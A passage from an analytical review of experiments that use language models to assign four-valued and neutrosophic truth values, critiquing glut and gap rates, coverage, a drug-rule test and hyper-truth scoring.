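On average, the two-question method raised macro-F1 by 0.06 and lowered coverage by 46 percentage points. It used about twice as many tokens. Allen and colleagues report that it also took about twice as long, but their measurements show 2.6 to 3 times as long. About 30% of all items were gluts. Gaps made up about 11% for the larger models and 20% for the smaller ones.

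### Accuracy at equal coverage

The gain in macro-F1 is hard to interpret because the calculation leaves out every item on which the system abstained. Suppose a model correctly answers 75% of 200 easy items and 55% of 200 hard ones, or 65% overall. If it abstains on all the hard items, its accuracy rises to 75% without any improvement in its answers.

Abstaining can still be valuable. A hospital may prefer a program that refers half its cases to a doctor over one that answers them all and makes more mistakes. But there are simpler ways to abstain, such as asking the model how confident it is in each true-or-false answer and keeping only the most confident ones. A fair test would keep about 55% of the answers, to match the coverage of the two-question method, and then compare the accuracy of the two methods. Allen and colleagues did not report this comparison.

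Choosing the best 55% of answers only requires confidence scores that are higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones. Their objection that models' scores are badly calibrated therefore matters less than it seems.

Their detailed results allow a partial check because they cover three kinds of prompt. The direct prompts contained only the question, the step-by-step prompts gave the model a procedure to follow, and the third kind added worked examples. These are the results for the two-question method, averaged over the six models.

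| Benchmark | Prompt | Gluts | Gaps | Coverage | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Direct | 11% | 14% | 75% | 0.65 |
| GPQA | Step by step | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0.64 |
| GPQA | With worked examples | 40% | 3% | 57% | 0.65 |
| SimpleQA | Direct | 8% | 29% | 63% | 0.67 |
| SimpleQA | Step by step | 44% | 11% | 45% | 0.68 |
| SimpleQA | With worked examples | 31% | 12% | 57% | 0.66 |

On GPQA, the direct prompts gave verdicts on 50% more items than the step-by-step prompts, with the same accuracy. If the extra gluts from the step-by-step prompts had mostly picked out items that the models would get wrong, accuracy on the remaining items should have risen. This isn't a clean test, because the step-by-step prompts also made the models slightly worse at the single true-or-false question, and the extra abstentions may have made up for that.

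Individual results also vary widely around the averages. On SimpleQA, worked examples raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.83 but lowered its coverage from 74% to 48%. On GPQA, the step-by-step prompts lowered GPT-4o Mini's macro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

### Conflicting knowledge or a leading question?

Allen and colleagues interpret a glut as a sign that the model's knowledge is contradictory, but their results make this doubtful. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o produced gluts for 6% of items with direct prompts and 56% with step-by-step prompts, although its knowledge was the same both times.

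The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the increase, since a good debater given the same prompts would also argue both sides. The step-by-step verification prompt tells the model that its goal is not to find fault, while the refutation prompt tells it to focus on "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect".

All four values could come from a single credence. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.5 in a statement. If it replies "verified" whenever its credence is above 0.4 and "refuted" whenever it is below 0.6, the statement is a glut. If it requires a credence above 0.6 to verify and below 0.4 to refute, the same statement is a gap. More lenient standards would therefore turn gaps into gluts. This is consistent with the effect of switching from direct to step-by-step prompts, which reduced gaps from 14% to 2% on GPQA and from 29% to 11% on SimpleQA.

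*When Verification Fails* (2026) provides related evidence from a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. As the instructions to the model went from strict to lenient, it accepted more true claims and more false ones, along a single smooth curve. The paper attributes differences between model families more to their default standards and strategies for verification than to their reasoning ability.

If gluts arise in this way, abstaining on them amounts to using a confidence threshold, but takes twice as much computation. Some gluts may still reflect a real conflict. A researcher could look for these by gradually making both questions stricter. Statements labeled Both only because the model has middling confidence in them should change to Neither, while those with strong evidence on each side should remain Both.

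Nobody seems to have run this test, or to have repeated the original experiment with the leading models of 2026. The best of them follow exact definitions of "not" very reliably, so giving them exact definitions of "verify" and "refute" might reduce the number of gluts.

The differences between model families also depend on the test. With step-by-step prompts on SimpleQA, the GPT models averaged 59% gluts and almost no gaps, the Llama models 53% gluts, and the Claude models 20% gluts and 30% gaps. Allen and colleagues describe these patterns as characteristic of each model. But with the same prompts on GPQA, the two Claude models produced gluts for 44% and 53% of items, close to the GPT models' 50% and 56%. The Claude models' lower glut rate seems to apply to obscure facts more than to science problems. Differences between subjects are even less certain, because the sample had only about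 11 questions on video games, which had the most gluts, and 14 on history, which had the fewest.

Every item in the two benchmarks has a definite right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether models recognise statements that are neither true nor false. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tests this with sentences about groups. If some patients improved on a drug and others did not, adults tend to judge both "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve" as neither true nor false. The language models in the study did so in only 5% of cases on average. They usually took the first sentence to mean that all the patients improved and the second to mean that none did.

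### The medication test

Allen and colleagues also tried the whole system on 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs, and deliberately made some of the rules wrong. One of the wrong rules produced a glut about valium.

1. The collection contains the false rule that all benzodiazepines are non-addictive, and the fact that valium is a benzodiazepine.
2. The program infers that valium is non-addictive.
3. It asks GPT-4o three times whether it can verify this and three times whether it can refute it. The majority answers are "cannot verify" and "refuted".
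4. The program records the refutation next to its own conclusion and reports a glut.

The program can then carry on with its other conclusions, such as that valium is a sedative, which GPT-4o confirms.

The program derived another 712 statements from its initial 228 and found 92 gluts and two gaps. The gluts included 25 conclusions that particular opioids are non-addictive and 11 that particular beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. One gap concerned whether aspirin is safe for the heart, which depends on the patient. The run took 760 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. Checking the 712 derived statements took 4,272 calls and 463 seconds, while deriving them took 0.006 seconds.

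These gluts are more informative than those in the factuality experiment. The glut about valium arose because GPT-4o's value for "valium is non-addictive" was False, which conflicted with a rule, much as two of Belnap's sources might disagree. GPT-4o's own answers about valium were not contradictory. The theorems describe a slightly different arrangement, in which the model's answers alone determine each atom's value.

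The test shows that the system can find errors of this kind, but not how reliably. The wrong rules contradicted well-known facts about common drugs, and the reported results omit how many planted errors the model missed and how many correct conclusions it refuted. The number of gluts also overstates the number of errors, because one bad rule about opioids can produce a glut for every opioid in the collection.

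The paraconsistent logic may not have been necessary either. A classical program would face explosion only if it added the model's refutations to its premises. It could instead compare each conclusion with the model's answer and list the disagreements. A paraconsistent logic becomes useful when the program must keep reasoning from both a conclusion and its refutation before anyone has corrected the rules. Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoning to future work.

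In the hospital example, the model has no information about the patient, so it should return a gap when asked whether she is allergic, and the conflict between the four reports would remain. The model could be more useful for checking the prescribing rules. If someone had entered a rule that patients with a penicillin allergy can take amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin, the model would probably refute the rule's conclusion.

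Allen and colleagues suggest adding relevant documents to the prompt, which would let the model use the four reports. It might then verify the allergy from three reports and refute it from the fourth, or it might treat one denial as too little to refute it. The truth value would depend on the standard of proof in the prompt, and a doctor would learn more from reading the reports than from that value.

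### Scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity

Another proposal is to ask the model for numerical scores. Neutrosophic logic, which the mathematician Florentin Smarandache introduced in the 1990s, gives each statement separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. Each score is between 0 and 1, and the three can add up to anything from 0 to 3. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four older GPT models to score five sentences this way, five times each. In 66% of the 100 replies, the scores added up to more than 1, a result they call "hyper-truth".

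| Sentence | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity | Replies with a total above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is false" | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 50% |
| The number of stars in the universe is even | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 55% |
| John is 1.75 metres tall, therefore he is tall | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 60% |
| It will rain in New York tomorrow | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 70% |
| Lying to save an innocent life is right and wrong at the same time | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 95% |

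A total above 1 is not good evidence of conflict, because a high indeterminacy score can also produce it. Truth and falsity added up to more than 1 on average only for the sentence about lying. The liar sentence, the standard example of a glut, had the lowest rate of hyper-truth, although Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache had predicted a very high rate.

They also compare the 66% with the rate that random scores would produce, which they put at 50%. The correct rate is 83%, because three random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1 five times in six. Random scores are a poor standard for judging a language model, but the models' totals exceeded 1 less often than random totals would, not more often as the 50% figure implies.

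The result for the sentence about lying has a simpler explanation. The sentence claims that the lie is both right and wrong, so its truth score of 0.61 applies to that whole claim and does not show that the models gave high scores to "lying is right" and "lying is wrong" separately.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache argue that probabilities hide uncertainty, and compare the scores with those from a prompt that requires the three numbers to add up to 1. On the sentence about the stars, this requirement lowered indeterminacy from 0.87 to 0.48. But the prompt wrongly treats "true", "false" and "uncertain" as alternatives, since the number of stars may be even without anyone knowing it. A probability of 0.5 that the number is even, with a note that there is no evidence either way, would describe this well.

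They also suggest replacing the part of the network that makes next-token probabilities add up to 1. But their experiment shows that this is unnecessary, since models with that part still wrote scores that added up to more than 1.

Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, ran a similar experiment on five models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found totals above 1 in 84% of replies. Some models' scores did not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. Mistral Medium 3.1, for example, usually gave the same scores (truth 0, indeterminacy 1, falsity 0) to the liar sentence and to statements about the number of stars and tomorrow's rain.

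Mason then asked the models to list what they could not evaluate and why. Mistral's explanations cited self-reference for the liar sentence and the impossibility of counting for the sentence about stars, and the two sets of explanations shared only about 7% of their words. This shows that written explanations contain information that the scores leave out. The low overlap is weaker evidence that the model distinguishes paradox from ignorance in general, because explanations about such different subjects would share few words anyway. When Mason dropped the scores and asked three of the models what made each sentence hard to judge, their answers included all the main themes again.

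An agent can represent degrees of conflict and ignorance with two numbers, one for truth and one for falsity, as in the Emmy robots and in *Free Quantification in Four-Valued and Fuzzy Bilattice-Valued Logics* (2023). Allen and colleagues' system could compute both numbers from the replies it already collects, using the share that verify the statement and the share that refute it. The numbers would still depend on how the prompts define "verify" and "refute".
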